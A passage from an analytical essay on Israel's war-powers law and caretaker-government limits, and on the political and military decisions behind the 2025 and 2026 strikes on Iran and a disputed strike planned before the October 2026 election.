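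Some Knesset members then wanted a quorum of at least half the Security Cabinet. Avi Dichter, who chaired the committee handling the bill, objected that it might be impossible to gather that many ministers in time. According to a Times of Israel article reposted by JISS, an Israeli think tank, he added a clause letting the prime minister and defense minister decide without the other ministers in extreme cases. In 2007, however, he had wanted more ministers involved in the decision about Syria's reactor.

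The committee was still arguing over the changes on the morning of 30 April 2018. Its legal adviser, Miri Frenkel-Shor, warned that they would let two people decide on a war, which she called unacceptable. Dichter answered that something could be legally unacceptable but acceptable in practice, according to the minutes in the Knesset's *Protocol No. 4* (2018). The Knesset passed the law that day by 62 votes to 41, one more than the 61 votes needed to change this Basic Law.

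Israeli prime ministers have often also served as defense minister, as Begin did in 1981, so the clause could have left the decision to one person. Amidror also disliked it, calling it a patch on a patch. The defense minister, Avigdor Lieberman, defended the law by saying that Israel had no time for "foot-dragging". His argument applies much better to a surprise attack on Israel than to a preventive strike, which the air force rehearses for months while ministers are available to consult.

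By late May the government had given in to public criticism and decided to reverse the clause, as Harkov (2018) reported in *Gov't backtracks on law allowing PM, defense minister to declare war*. The Knesset repealed it on 17 July by 77 votes to 16, according to The Jewish Press (2018). The repeal calls for "as wide a panel as possible" to make such decisions, as translated in Jewish News' *Knesset restores war powers to cabinet, saying PM can’t act alone*. But section 40 still sets no minimum number of ministers.

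The prime minister also kept the power to choose whether the Security Cabinet or the full cabinet would decide. Ofer Shelah, an opposition member of the committee, had argued that a prime minister without a majority in the Security Cabinet might turn to the full cabinet to find one. Dina Zilber, a deputy attorney general, replied that this would only subject the decision to a stricter standard, since more ministers would share responsibility for it.

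### When an operation counts as war

Section 40 also says that it does not prevent "other military actions" needed for defense. The government must report these to the Knesset committee, but the section does not specify who must approve them. Whether ministers must vote can therefore depend on whether an operation counts as war.

The 2006 Lebanon war began when Olmert's government approved an air attack on Hezbollah's long-range rockets. Perl Finkel and Sher think it did so without understanding where the attack might lead. Yossi Beilin, an opposition politician, took the government to the Supreme Court, which ruled on 1 August, during the fighting. The judges did not make the government declare war, but they wrote, in a passage that Reshumot quotes, that section 40 is meant to prevent significant fighting without a cabinet decision and parliamentary oversight. They also noted that "war"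 can mean different things in different laws and does not depend on a formal declaration. The ruling gave section 40 a broad purpose but left the government a lot of freedom in how it described its operations.

The 2018 amendment tried to close this gap by also covering operations that are almost certain to lead to war. The notes to the bill describe war by its effects, such as serious harm to civilians at home, a wide call-up of reservists and damage to the economy. Benny Begin, a Likud member of the committee and Menachem Begin's son, thought "close to certainty" implied a precision that nobody had, and proposed "real concern" instead. He also complained that governments avoid the word "war" for their own reasons. Omer Bar-Lev, from the opposition, answered that some measure of probability was necessary because any operation might lead to war. The government insisted on near certainty.

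Section 40 sets a very high bar. Dichter told the committee that ministers discuss many operations with a 20, 30 or 50 percent chance of war. None of those would require a vote under the section's wording. Shelah thought the law obviously covered an attack like the one on Syria's reactor. But the service chiefs had told ministers in 2007 that war was unlikely, so that attack would probably not meet the test unless bombing another country's reactor counts as starting a war in itself. An attack on Iran would easily meet it, because Iran can be expected to fire missiles at Israeli cities.

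The prime minister and defense minister can still order a military operation by themselves if it falls below the threshold for cabinet approval. Prime Minister Lapid and Defense Minister Gantz did not convene the Security Cabinet before their Gaza operation of August 2022. The attorney general approved, and Israel called up 25,000 reservists, according to Eichner's Hebrew explainer for Ynet (2026).

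The 2010 readiness order, which Dagan said might be illegal without cabinet approval, was probably lawful. Section 40 then covered only starting a war, and putting forces on alert is not the same as starting one. Under today's wording, a critic would have to show that the alert was a significant military operation and that war was almost certain to follow. Ashkenazi feared that the preparations could start a war, not that they almost certainly would, and Netanyahu and Barak were able to drop the order. Dagan would have been right if the two men had already decided to attack and the order was their first step, because that decision belonged to the full cabinet.

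### October 2023 and the attacks on Iran

On the night of 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas attacked, the Security Cabinet approved a war under section 40. The government announced the decision the next day, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Security cabinet approves declaration of war*. Israel was already at war, so ministers did not have to judge how likely a war was.

Section 40 requires a decision by the cabinet or the Security Cabinet for operations like the June 2025 and February 2026 attacks on Iran. Their exact legal form is harder to establish than that of October 2023, because section 35 of the same Basic Law makes ministers' deliberations and decisions on state security secret unless the government or the prime minister permits publication. An announcement that ministers approved an attack does not reveal what text they approved, whether the prime minister made the required finding,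 or how much they left to him and the defense minister. The secrecy protects the operation, but afterward it makes it hard for the public to check whether the government followed the law.

### A caretaker government's powers

An Israeli government keeps its power to go to war after an election, even if it lost. Section 30 provides only that the outgoing government continues to perform its functions until the Knesset approves a new one. The Israel Democracy Institute's *What Powers Does a Caretaker Government Have?* notes that the term "caretaker government" does not appear in the law. The one special provision for such a government expands its powers by letting it replace a minister without the Knesset's approval.

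The limits on a caretaker government come from the courts and the attorney general. The main precedent is a 2001 Supreme Court case, *Weiss v. Prime Minister of Israel*, about diplomatic negotiations that Ehud Barak conducted after resigning. The court held that a caretaker government must show restraint and avoid significant steps unless there is a "vital public need for action". Judges also hold its decisions to a stricter standard of reasonableness. The concern is that an outgoing government could leave its successor with a situation it cannot reverse (Zimuky and Eichner, 2026, *Israel's caretaker government can go to war with Iran despite legal constraints*). The attorney general's guidelines tell ministers to consult their ministry's legal adviser before any decision outside routine administration.

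Lawyers and politicians disagree about how far a caretaker government's duty of restraint applies to war. *Caretaker role could limit Netanyahu but not rule out war with Iran* (Bayer, 2026) quotes Or Asher, a researcher at the Tachlith Institute in Tel Aviv, who calls security "the clearest exception" to that duty. *Can Netanyahu legally launch a war against Iran before elections?* (Eichner, 2026) quotes Oved Yehezkel, a former cabinet secretary, who thinks the limits mainly concern appointments and budgets. It also quotes Lapid, who was himself a caretaker prime minister in August 2022. He says that such a government must not "take steps that fundamentally change reality", but adds that this is a question for legal experts.

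The two precedents do not settle the argument, because neither was a large war that Israel chose to begin. In May 2021 a caretaker government fought Hamas after Hamas fired rockets toward Jerusalem, and the 2022 operation followed a specific warning of an attack.

A preventive strike does not easily fit the *Weiss* test because the enemy is not about to attack. The government would have to show that Israel would lose its chance to act if it waited for a new government to take office, which is easier to show for a reactor about to start than for centrifuges. A caretaker government is also the least answerable to the Knesset, since the newly elected members have never voted confidence in it.

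In practice, the court is unlikely to stop a strike. Judges would probably learn of it after it had begun, and Zimuky and Eichner expect them to intervene little in any case.

### The law, the generals and Washington

Section 40 does little to restrain a prime minister whose ministers are loyal. Perl Finkel and Sher write that the Security Cabinet almost never votes against the prime minister's view. In October 2026 Zimuky and Eichner thought it reasonable to assume that Netanyahu's ministers would approve a war unanimously.

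The law matters more when ministers or officers are already reluctant. Anat Assif, a Justice Ministry lawyer, told the Knesset committee in 2018 that a decision on war made outside the cabinet or Security Cabinet would lack authority. A chief of staff who is ordered to start a war by the prime minister alone can therefore ask for a vote without being insubordinate. The need for a vote also gives wavering ministers some power. According to Barak, the 2011 plan to attack Iran failed because Yaalon and Steinitz changed their minds. Their reversal would have mattered less if Barak and Netanyahu could have decided alone.

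The service chiefs have probably been a stronger restraint than the law. Perl Finkel and Sher argue that a prime minister is unlikely to act without the chiefs' support, and cite as proof that Israel ordered no strike between 2010 and 2012. Their claim is slightly overstated, since Begin overruled two of the chiefs, though not his chief of staff. The chiefs' objections can also be temporary. According to Zimuky and Eichner, Eyal Zamir reportedly opposed attacking Iran before the October 2026 election but not the operation itself.

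On Iran, the United States is probably the strongest restraint of the three, although Israeli law gives it no role. In November 2026 the law did not bar Netanyahu's caretaker government from attacking, but President Trump said he saw no need to resume strikes and hoped for an agreement with Iran (*Can Netanyahu launch another war against Iran while leading a caretaker government?*, The Jerusalem Post). Netanyahu could satisfy section 40 with his own ministers' votes, but he still needed American help.

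## The decision to strike Iran in June 2025

On the evening of 12 June 2025 Netanyahu won the Security Cabinet's unanimous approval to attack Iran, and the air force struck a few hours later. He had never forced a vote on an attack between 2009 and 2012. The service chiefs had resisted him in 2010, but their successors had spent months planning the 2025 campaign.

### From an order to prepare to a date

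In a wartime broadcast covered in Ynetnews' *Netanyahu*, Prime Minister Netanyahu said that in November 2024 he had ordered the elimination of Iran's nuclear program. He expected Iran to hurry toward a bomb as its allies collapsed. Israel Hayom's *This was the moment Israel decided to strike Iran without US support* (2025) cites an Israeli official who said the preparations were for a strike with or without American involvement.

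This was still an order to prepare, and Netanyahu chose not to strike that winter. Israel's October attack had left the nuclear sites exposed, but according to The Jerusalem Post, Hezbollah was still firing rockets at northern Israel every day and Hamas held about 100 hostages. Israeli officials were also almost sure that Trump would accept an attack by the middle of 2025, so they saw no reason to rush.

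The army didn't have a workable plan yet, either. At the end of November, Military Intelligence and the air force held a ten-hour conference on how to cripple Iran before it could hit back in force. About 120 soldiers and officers then looked for a single weak point. The Jerusalem Post reports that by January they thought they might have to tell ministers they couldn't achieve a quick victory. In February or March they switched to planning simultaneous attacks on many kinds of targets, and by April they had a plan.

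*Operation Narnia*, Ynetnews' summary of an investigation by The Washington Post and the American program Frontline, says Netanyahu showed Trump four options for attacking Iran at the White House in February: Israel could attack alone, lead with a little American help, attack jointly with the United States, or let the Americans lead. Shih, Strobel and Mekhennet report in *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year* that by March, senior Israeli officials were saying privately that they would strike by June at the latest, whatever Trump decided. One reason was that they expected Iran to have rebuilt its air defenses by the second half of the year.

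Netanyahu says that the strike was originally set for late April but that various circumstances prevented it. He didn't mention Trump, but Shih and colleagues report that the delay came when Trump summoned him to Washington on 7 April and told him that the United States would negotiate directly with Iran. On 12 April Trump gave Iran 60 days to reach a deal.

Israeli officials feared that Trump would let Iran keep enriching uranium and lobbied his team to demand more. Their trust in him fell further on 6 May, when he made a separate truce with the Houthis, the Yemeni militia that was firing missiles at Israel. The Jerusalem Post suggests that without this truce Israel might have delayed the war or never started it. This is speculation, but it usefully challenges accounts in which the attack became inevitable in 2024. Netanyahu said he chose the exact date about two weeks ahead. Israel Hayom's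 *The perfect deception* (2025) reports that the operation order was signed on Monday 9 June.

### Why the service chiefs now agreed

For years the army had expected a strike to delay an Iranian bomb by only a few years and to start a difficult war with Hezbollah. Ilnai (2025) describes in *The untold story of the Iran war* how this view shaped the army's spending. While Gadi Eisenkot was chief of staff, from 2015 to 2019, Military Intelligence concentrated on Lebanon, partly because the 2015 nuclear agreement was limiting Iran's nuclear program. After Trump left the agreement, Eisenkot's successor, Aviv Kochavi, moved people and money to work on Iran. In the spring of 2023 the air force set up a small team to plan how to take control of Iran's skies.

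The military changes of 2024 left Hezbollah unable to retaliate as it once could have, which removed much of the second objection. The first objection remained, because nobody had found a way to make the delay to Iran's program permanent and Israel still couldn't destroy Fordow. The planners tried to gain more time by killing scientists as well as bombing the plants. Killing Mohsen Fakhrizadeh alone had not stopped the program, so they chose about a dozen scientists from a list of 100.

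The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 also changed how Israelis judged the risk of waiting. JISS's *Why Israel's Attack on Iran Was Not a Complete Surprise* argues that it destroyed any remaining illusions about that risk. The attack probably also made the intelligence services' assurances less credible, because they had believed that Hamas was deterred and had failed to warn of the attack. In 2011 Meir Dagan, the retiring head of Mossad, could tell Israelis that Iran was years from a bomb and expect them to believe him. After the attack, his successors were in a much weaker position to promise that they would notice in time if Iran moved to build one.

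Some of the agreement came from personnel changes. In April 2024, after Iran's first missile attack, Eisenkot, by then a minister, opposed hitting even one air-defense system near a nuclear site. He and Benny Gantz left the government that June. By October, Yoav Gallant, the defense minister, and Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, wanted to hit Iran hard but spare its nuclear program to keep President Biden's support. Netanyahu dismissed Gallant in November and replaced him with Israel Katz, a party loyalist with little military experience. Eyal Zamir succeeded Halevi in early 2025.

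The best evidence that circumstances also mattered comes from David Barnea, who headed Mossad throughout. In 2024 he wanted American backing for any Israeli action against Iran, and by 2025 he expected to get it. The Economist's *Inside the spy dossier that led Israel to war* adds that the intelligence services had clashed with Netanyahu over Iran before, so their support for this war deserves some weight.

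In 1981 the heads of Mossad and Military Intelligence opposed the raid on Iraq, and in 2010 the army, Mossad and Shin Bet all opposed an attack on Iran. No comparable split has come to light for June 2025. The Israelis who criticized the timing took no part in the decision. One of them, Danny Citrinowicz, who once ran the Iran desk in Military Intelligence's research department, told Shih and colleagues that Israel should have given diplomacy a chance.

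### The meeting of 12 June

Officials told ministers that the meeting was about the hostages in Gaza. On arrival, each minister signed a secrecy agreement. All Israel News' *How did Israel manage to keep the opening strike secret* reports that guards also took their phones and kept the ministers in a closed compound until the first explosions in Iran. Begin's ministers had signed secrecy pledges in 1980, but they then went home and had to keep the secret for seven months.

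Zamir later recalled a crowded, tense room, a prayer read by the cabinet secretary and a vote by show of hands, according to Israel National News. He said he had presented the final operational plan. The Jerusalem Post reports that only a handful of officials, including Netanyahu, Barnea and the strategic affairs minister, Ron Dermer, heard the full version. If both accounts are right, most ministers approved the war after hearing only an outline of the plan. They also could not consult anyone outside the meeting, so a minister who began to have doubts there would have had difficulty checking them.

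Netanyahu's office had spent two weeks misleading Iran through the Israeli press. It let reporters believe that he was about to take a holiday, that Dermer and Barnea were flying to Washington, and that Trump had forbidden an attack. On 12 June a television channel reported that Zamir and the air force commander, Tomer Bar, had told Netanyahu that Israel could not act alone. Ilnai lists this report among the planted stories. The story was easy to believe because another chief of staff had similarly resisted Netanyahu 15 years earlier.

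Because of this campaign, newspaper reports from early June are bad evidence of what Trump wanted. A source with direct knowledge of the planning told The Washington Post that stories of a rift were untrue. Yet a few days into the war, The Jerusalem Post wrote that Trump had asked Netanyahu to wait some months and that Netanyahu had refused. Trump probably preferred more talks, but he knew about the attack and kept sharing intelligence. Netanyahu had considerably more encouragement from Trump than Olmert had from George W. Bush in 2007, when Olmert treated Bush's lack of objection as permission to strike Syria.

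### One set of facts and two readings

US and Israeli analysts disagreed about Iran's nuclear program much less than their governments' public statements suggest. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorized one. Three months later Israel said that Iran was approaching a "point of no return".

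Both thought the research they had noticed in 2024 would let Iran build a bomb faster if Khamenei ordered one. The CIA thought Iran could make a crude device in about six months, though not one that would fit on a missile. Israeli officials reported work on explosives, neutron experiments and multi-point detonation, which sets off a shell of explosives at many points at once to crush the core evenly. Jacob Nagel, a longtime adviser to Netanyahu, admitted there was never a "smoking gun" for a forbidden advance. Israeli officials also accepted that Khamenei had not given the order, according to a person they briefed.

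Israel's dossier did contain some new claims. According to a source cited by The Economist, which had not seen the documents, the dossier described a secret "Special Progress Group" of weapons scientists that had stepped up its work in late 2024. The group had allegedly hidden some nuclear material from inspectors and was about to meet the commanders of Iran's missile force. Israel took the planned meeting as a sign that Iran would soon start planning to fit a warhead to a missile. The American physicist David Albright, whom intelligence agencies consult, said that Western services accepted most of the dossier, but that the hidden material and the planned meeting were new to him. American agencies were reportedly skeptical.

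The meeting can't explain the decision to attack, because Israeli officials had made that decision by March. At most it affected the date.

American analysts were mainly asking whether Khamenei had decided to build a bomb, and they concluded that he had not. The Israelis were mainly asking whether they would find out in time if he did. Suppose Iran needs six months to build a bomb after the order, and Israel needs one month to organize an attack. Israel then has five months to discover the order. If scientists do enough work in advance to cut the six months to two, Israel has only one month, even though Khamenei has still not decided to build a bomb. Such research could therefore make Israel much less likely to find out in time without changing the American assessment.

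Iran's uranium stock also supported Israel's worry. The IAEA (2025) reported that the stock of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent had grown by 133.8 kilograms between early February and 17 May, reaching 408.6 kilograms. So Iran was adding roughly one weapon's worth a month, and about nine-tenths of the new material came from Fordow.

A stockpile does not by itself amount to a weapons program. In April, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that Iran had the pieces of a puzzle and might one day put them together, according to Just Security. On 17 June, during the war, he said that his agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

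On 12 June the IAEA's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran had broken its inspection agreement, according to UN Geneva (2025). It was the first such finding in about 20 years. The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), dealt mostly with Iran's failure since 2019 to explain nuclear material and equipment from a secret program that ended in the early 2000s. It also said that inspectors could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons, and it endorsed the talks between Washington and Tehran. The vote strengthened Israel's diplomatic case for the attack, but it came three days after the operation order.

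The weakest part of Israel's argument was the claim that time had run out. Netanyahu acknowledged in interviews that Iran was still months or a year from a weapon. The Jerusalem Post called the "point of no return" at least partly spin. Its sources had said not long before that Iran was not so close, and Israel had obviously penetrated the program deeply, though that did not necessarily reveal what Khamenei had told the scientists. The Jerusalem Post put the real deadline at October 2025, when other governments would lose the power to restore UN sanctions quickly.

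Ariel Levite, a former Israeli security official, dismissed the dispute as "hairsplitting", since Iran was extremely close to a bomb on either reading. But the difference matters for judging the attack. The evidence supports Israel's claim that its warning time was shrinking, but doesn't show that Iran was about to build a bomb, let alone use one, so the strike was preventive. The person Israeli officials had briefed did not think their analysts had distorted the intelligence, but accused Netanyahu of "taking the inch and running a mile with it".

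### The Knesset vote and the timetable

Netanyahu had strong political reasons to want a success. He was on trial for corruption, his popularity had fallen after the Hamas attack of October 2023, and polls showed him losing the next election. At about 3 a.m. on 12 June, less than a day before the strike, his government survived a vote to dissolve parliament, which Associated Press' *Netanyahu's government survives vote to dissolve Israel's parliament* (2025) called its most serious challenge since the attack.

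The dispute was over conscription. Ultra-Orthodox parties in the coalition wanted students at religious schools to remain exempt from the army, and the opposition hoped they would be angry enough to help dissolve the Knesset. Yuli Edelstein, the Likud chairman of the Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee, had insisted on penalties for students who ignored the draft. He agreed to postpone some of the penalties, as Jewish Insider's *Knesset votes down bill to call early election* (2025) reports, and the parties accepted another week of negotiations. The bill to dissolve the Knesset failed by 61 votes to 53. Only two of the 18 ultra-Orthodox members supported it, according to Global News.

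Israel's military timetable for the attack was much older than the vote, though the two events came close together. Israel had planned to strike in April and had decided by March to do so no later than June. Much of this chronology comes from Netanyahu and anonymous Israeli officials, who had an interest in denying a political motive. Better evidence comes from American intelligence agencies, which detected the preparations from late 2024 and warned that Israel would probably attack in the first half of 2025.

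Israel had reasons to act in June besides the end of Trump's 60 days. Iran might have discovered the drones and launchers that Mossad had hidden on its territory. Israeli officials were also anticipating the retirement of General Michael Kurilla, the American commander who had helped them plan.

The order of events also fits the theory poorly. Netanyahu had already won the Knesset vote when the Security Cabinet met. Losing it would not have stopped him from attacking, because the bill was only at its preliminary stage and an Israeli government keeps its war powers until a new one takes office.

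If the two events were connected, the war plan probably helped the coalition rather than the other way around. The Jerusalem Post suggests the coming attack helped persuade Edelstein to compromise, and calls this "probably just a plus". The crisis was also useful cover, since Iran had reason to think Netanyahu was busy saving his government.

Netanyahu may also have wanted to restore his reputation more broadly, but he had pressed for an attack on Iran since 2009, before his trial and the disaster of October 2023. Domestic politics may have made him more willing to take the risk, but they did not determine when Israel struck.

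### What the war did for Netanyahu in the polls

The attack was very popular among Jewish Israelis, but it gained Netanyahu's coalition few seats in the polls. *Netanyahu sees poll boost after Iran war* (The New Arab, 2025) reports that a Channel 12 poll after the ceasefire gave Likud 26 seats, four more than three weeks earlier. Most of that gain came from Likud's coalition partners. The coalition as a whole had 49 seats, far short of a majority and of the 64 it won in 2022. The National (2025) reports that sources close to Netanyahu told the channel he was disappointed. Another poll, in The Jerusalem Post (2025), showed his bloc rising only from 46 seats to 48.

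Likud also gained about four seats after the 1981 raid and lost them within weeks. Its 2025 gain seems to have faded almost as fast. By August 2025 Likud was down to 21 seats in a Maariv poll, according to The Jerusalem Post, although different pollsters' figures are not strictly comparable. The conscription truce did not last either. The government lost its Knesset majority in July, according to PISM, a Polish research institute.

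Voters could evidently approve of the war and still want a different prime minister. Two days after the fighting stopped, Krämer (2025) judged in *Israel-Iran war* that Netanyahu's future would depend on Gaza.

### The American bombers

Israel began the war without a commitment from Trump to finish it. On 15 June his administration sent Iran a last offer through Qatar. The United States would lift all sanctions if Iran stopped supporting Hezbollah and Hamas and converted Fordow and its other working plants so that they could not enrich uranium. Iran refused. Freiberg's *When Trump joined the war* cites an Israeli television report that Trump made his decision on 18 June.

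Early on 22 June, Iranian time, B-2 bombers dropped twelve 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow, most of them down two ventilation shafts, and two on Natanz. Leon Panetta had shown Ehud Barak a video of this type of bomb more than a decade earlier. More than two dozen cruise missiles hit the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Ynetnews reports that Israeli ministers watched the attack live and applauded.

Israel's own aims had already gone beyond the nuclear program. According to a leaked transcript described in Iran International's *Israel weighed killing Khamenei in secret war plans* (2025), Netanyahu told a small group of ministers on 14 June that the goals included killing Khamenei and setting fire to fuel depots in Tehran. Israel did not kill Khamenei in that war. Trump announced a ceasefire on 23 June. Hours before it was due to begin, Israeli aircraft made their heaviest attacks of the war, and Trump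 said publicly he was not happy with Israel, according to Michigan Public's *Israel was once deterred from striking Iran* (2025). The fighting ended on 24 June.

Iran's government counted 1,062 dead, including 276 civilians. Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel. The attacks on scientists were precise enough to hit particular apartments, but they also killed families and neighbors. The strike on the physicist Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi killed ten civilians in his building, including a two-month-old baby. Another strike missed its target, Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber, and killed his 17-year-old son. Saber went to a relative's home for the mourning, and Israel killed him there on the last day of the war, along with 15 civilians.

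### What was left of the program

Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program grew over time. The early estimates that Berenji cites started at several months, but by late 2025 Israeli, American and IAEA officials generally spoke of years, though they did not accept Trump's word "obliterated". Grossi called the damage "very substantial". Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, said in Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2025) that killing the scientists had "zero impact", a claim that also warrants skepticism.

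The estimates vary partly because they measure different things. Replacing the thousands of centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow would take years, but making one bomb from uranium already enriched to 60 percent would take far fewer machines, and Iran might have some hidden. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, June 27, 2025* (2025) reported that European governments initially assessed the stock of highly enriched uranium to be largely intact.

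Analysts also disagreed about how much the loss of the plant at Isfahan, which turned uranium gas into metal for a bomb's core, would hinder Iran. One nuclear analyst, cited in Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, July 3, 2025* (2025), thought Iran could make enough metal for a weapon within weeks without the plant. The Washington Post's reporters considered its loss a real obstacle, and in March 2026 they had seen no sign that Iran had rebuilt it.

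By then they had also found no large-scale reconstruction at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz, and no evidence that Iran had dug out the uranium. To use it, Iran would have had to recover it, move it in secret, enrich it further, convert it to metal and build the rest of the weapon. But Iran had kept working on a deeper site called Pickaxe Mountain, which inspectors had never visited. Iran said the site was for assembling centrifuges. It had also rebuilt the buildings at its bombed missile factories.

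The IAEA stopped its inspections when the bombing began and had not returned to the damaged sites by March 2026. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, reports that Iran had agreed on a process for resuming inspections but canceled it in November 2025 after the agency's board demanded information about its enriched uranium. Before the war, inspectors could report Iran's stock to a tenth of a kilogram. Their last figure, an estimate for 13 June, was 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent. In March 2026 Grossi said he believed much of it was still at Isfahan, but without an inspection he could not rule out that Iran had moved some.

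## The 2026 war with Iran and the dispute over a strike at election time

Israel and the United States were already at war with Iran again when Grossi said in March 2026 that he could not rule out that Iran had moved its uranium. They had attacked on 28 February and killed Ali Khamenei on the first day. The nuclear program was still a target, but Netanyahu and Trump now also said openly that they hoped to bring down Iran's government.

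### How an uprising became part of the plan

Mossad officials had studied for years how to start a revolt in Iran and had dismissed the idea as futile. After the June 2025 war, Mossad's chief, David Barnea, reversed that policy and drew up a plan in which several days of bombing and assassinations would encourage Iran's opposition to rise up. Netanyahu adopted the plan. Senior American officials heard about it in mid-January 2026 and were hopeful despite their doubts.

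Protests over Iran's collapsing economy began on 28 December 2025 and spread to more than 100 cities. Iranian forces killed thousands of people in January (3,117 by the government's own count, about 7,000 according to an American human rights group). Defense Minister Israel Katz later said that Israel had planned to attack in mid-2026 but moved the date to February because of the protests.

On 11 February, according to The New York Times, Netanyahu spent an hour in the White House Situation Room telling Trump that the Islamic Republic was ready to fall and that a joint attack was certain to succeed. Vice President JD Vance and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned Trump against it, and the head of the CIA called Netanyahu's outline "farcical". Trump approved the attack on 26 February. On 27 February, Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating between Washington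 and Tehran, announced that Iran had agreed never to stockpile enriched uranium and to accept full inspections. The bombing began on 28 February.

Netanyahu seems to have met less resistance at home than Trump did. The army and Mossad both favored a major operation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu asked Gofman about op. against Iran without notifying Eyal Zamir*.

An anonymous American source said Trump acted on intelligence that Iran was about to fire missiles first, which would make the attack pre-emptive. But Israel had been planning the attack for months, and Netanyahu had argued on 11 February that Iran's government was weak, so a last-minute warning could at most have changed the date.

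### Whether this was still the Begin Doctrine

In the 2026 war Israel again bombed an enemy's nuclear sites, which fits Begin's promise. The attempt to overthrow Iran's government fits it less easily, since Begin left Saddam Hussein in power after the 1981 raid and Olmert took care to avoid embarrassing Bashar al-Assad.

A supporter of the war could argue that stopping Iran's nuclear program requires removing its government. Bombing only delays a government that still wants a bomb, as Begin conceded when he promised to destroy any replacement for Osirak. If Israel must otherwise attack Iran every year or two, removing the people who would rebuild might seem preferable. The argument is serious, but it makes success depend on something no air force can achieve alone. The pilots in 1981 could see that they had hit the reactor, while success in 2026 also required unarmed Iranians to defeat the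 forces that had just shot thousands of them.

They did not try, at least in large numbers. On 20 March Netanyahu admitted that "you can't do revolutions from the air". Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the American objectives had never had anything to do with Iran's leadership, although Trump had told Iranians on the first day to take over their government. In June Trump said he had "never cared about regime change", but on 1 September, after a new round of American strikes, he again called on Iranians to rise up.

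The timing is the best evidence that this was a different kind of war. In 1981 and 2007, Israel timed its strikes to hit reactors before they started operating. In 2026, by Katz's account, it attacked months early because Iran's government looked vulnerable, a reason unrelated to how close Iran was to a bomb.

### The course of the war and what it left

The heavy bombing lasted for weeks. In the first days alone, the Iranian Red Crescent counted 201 dead, at least 150 of them civilians, including people killed in an airstrike on a school in Minab. Iran attacked Israel and America's allies in the Gulf and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas had passed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump blocked Netanyahu's request to launch Israeli strike on Iran*. A ceasefire in June soon collapsed, and the two sides have exchanged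 fire sporadically since. In November the Democrats won the midterm elections partly by attacking Trump's handling of the war, and Trump told The Wall Street Journal that "Iran was part of the loss."

The effect on Iran's nuclear program is much less clear. Just before the war, the IAEA reportedly found that Iran had kept highly enriched uranium at an underground site undamaged by the 2025 bombing. During the election campaign, Netanyahu said Iran had resumed its nuclear program and Israel had to act at once. Eyal Zamir, the chief of staff who had commanded the army in both wars with Iran, consistently said there was no imminent threat. The Jerusalem Post's *Eisenkot's potential rise to power could reshape Israel's approach to Iran* predicted that Gadi Eisenkot, Netanyahu's main rival, would put the danger at least six to 12 months away, as Zamir did.

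These claims are compatible, because Iran may well have started to rebuild while still many months from a weapon. If so, Israel had good reason to plan another attack but no obvious need to carry it out before the 27 October election.

### The strikes that did not happen in October

The Israeli army was ready for a multi-day attack on Iran on the weekend of 10 October, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump blocked Netanyahu's planned October offensive against Iran*. The planners had chosen nuclear sites, government targets and civilian infrastructure, and meant the operation to be larger than February's. Israel canceled it after Trump objected because he did not want a new war before the midterms on 3 November.

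Ronen Bergman (2026) reports in a Hebrew article for Ynet that the Americans had asked Israel to be ready for an attack but had set no date. In his account, Netanyahu tried to turn this request into a strike on any date before the election. Zamir and the air force commander opposed him, American forces were not fully prepared, and Trump was undecided.

On 19 October the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, secretly met Netanyahu and Katz at an air base in southern Israel. Iran was reportedly the main subject, but they did not invite Zamir, the officer who would have had to carry out any attack. Israeli television attributed this to confidentiality, which is an odd reason to exclude him.

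Security officials told Bergman that by then Netanyahu had given up on an airstrike and was looking for a smaller operation, "not necessarily an airstrike", that Iran could not ignore. They believed he wanted Iran to retaliate, because that would restart the war. Bergman stresses that this was their assessment of his motives and that none of them had heard him say it.

The dispute became public on 25 October, two days before the vote. Israel's Channel 12 reported that Zamir had received an instruction concerning Iran and had asked for a thorough discussion before carrying it out. He also wanted signed, written legal guarantees, a rare demand according to i24NEWS's *IDF fears Iran confrontation could be used to influence Israeli elections* (2026). An unnamed source said the action could lead to a sudden confrontation with Iran.

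Zamir's reported demand for a signature was more practical than Dagan's legal objection of 2010, because a signature would have made it harder for Netanyahu to deny responsibility later. A prime minister could try to avoid a cabinet vote by saying a small provocation was unlikely to lead to war. But if Bergman's sources were right, the provocation was meant to start a war, and ministers should have voted on it.

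There is no sign that they did. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu to convene Israel's Security Cabinet*, the Security Cabinet did not meet between 5 October and the middle of November.

### What the newspapers reported and the government denied

The New York Times confirmed much of this on 26 October. Ynet's *Netanyahu sought Iran strike ahead of elections, IDF chief resisted, report says* (2026) lists its sources as three senior defense officials and three other people briefed on the matter. They said that Netanyahu had sought a strike for weeks and that Zamir had resisted. Five of the six thought fighting might still resume after the vote, since another war could help Netanyahu form and lead a national unity government. Only two of the six mentioned the smaller operation, and they did not say what it was.

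CNN instead emphasized Trump's role, quoting an Israeli security source who said that Netanyahu "really wanted" a joint attack before the election and that Trump "did not give a green light". According to Israel National News' *Netanyahu rejects CNN report that Trump blocked Iran strike* (2026), American officials had asked Netanyahu to wait until they were ready to fight alongside Israel, which is a request for delay rather than a refusal.

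*CNN* (2026), a secondhand summary in the Russian state newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, adds that Zamir had warned Caine that a strike would force Israel to postpone the election, and that this warning influenced Trump. If so, Zamir helped a foreign government block his own prime minister, but the summary is weak evidence for such a serious claim.

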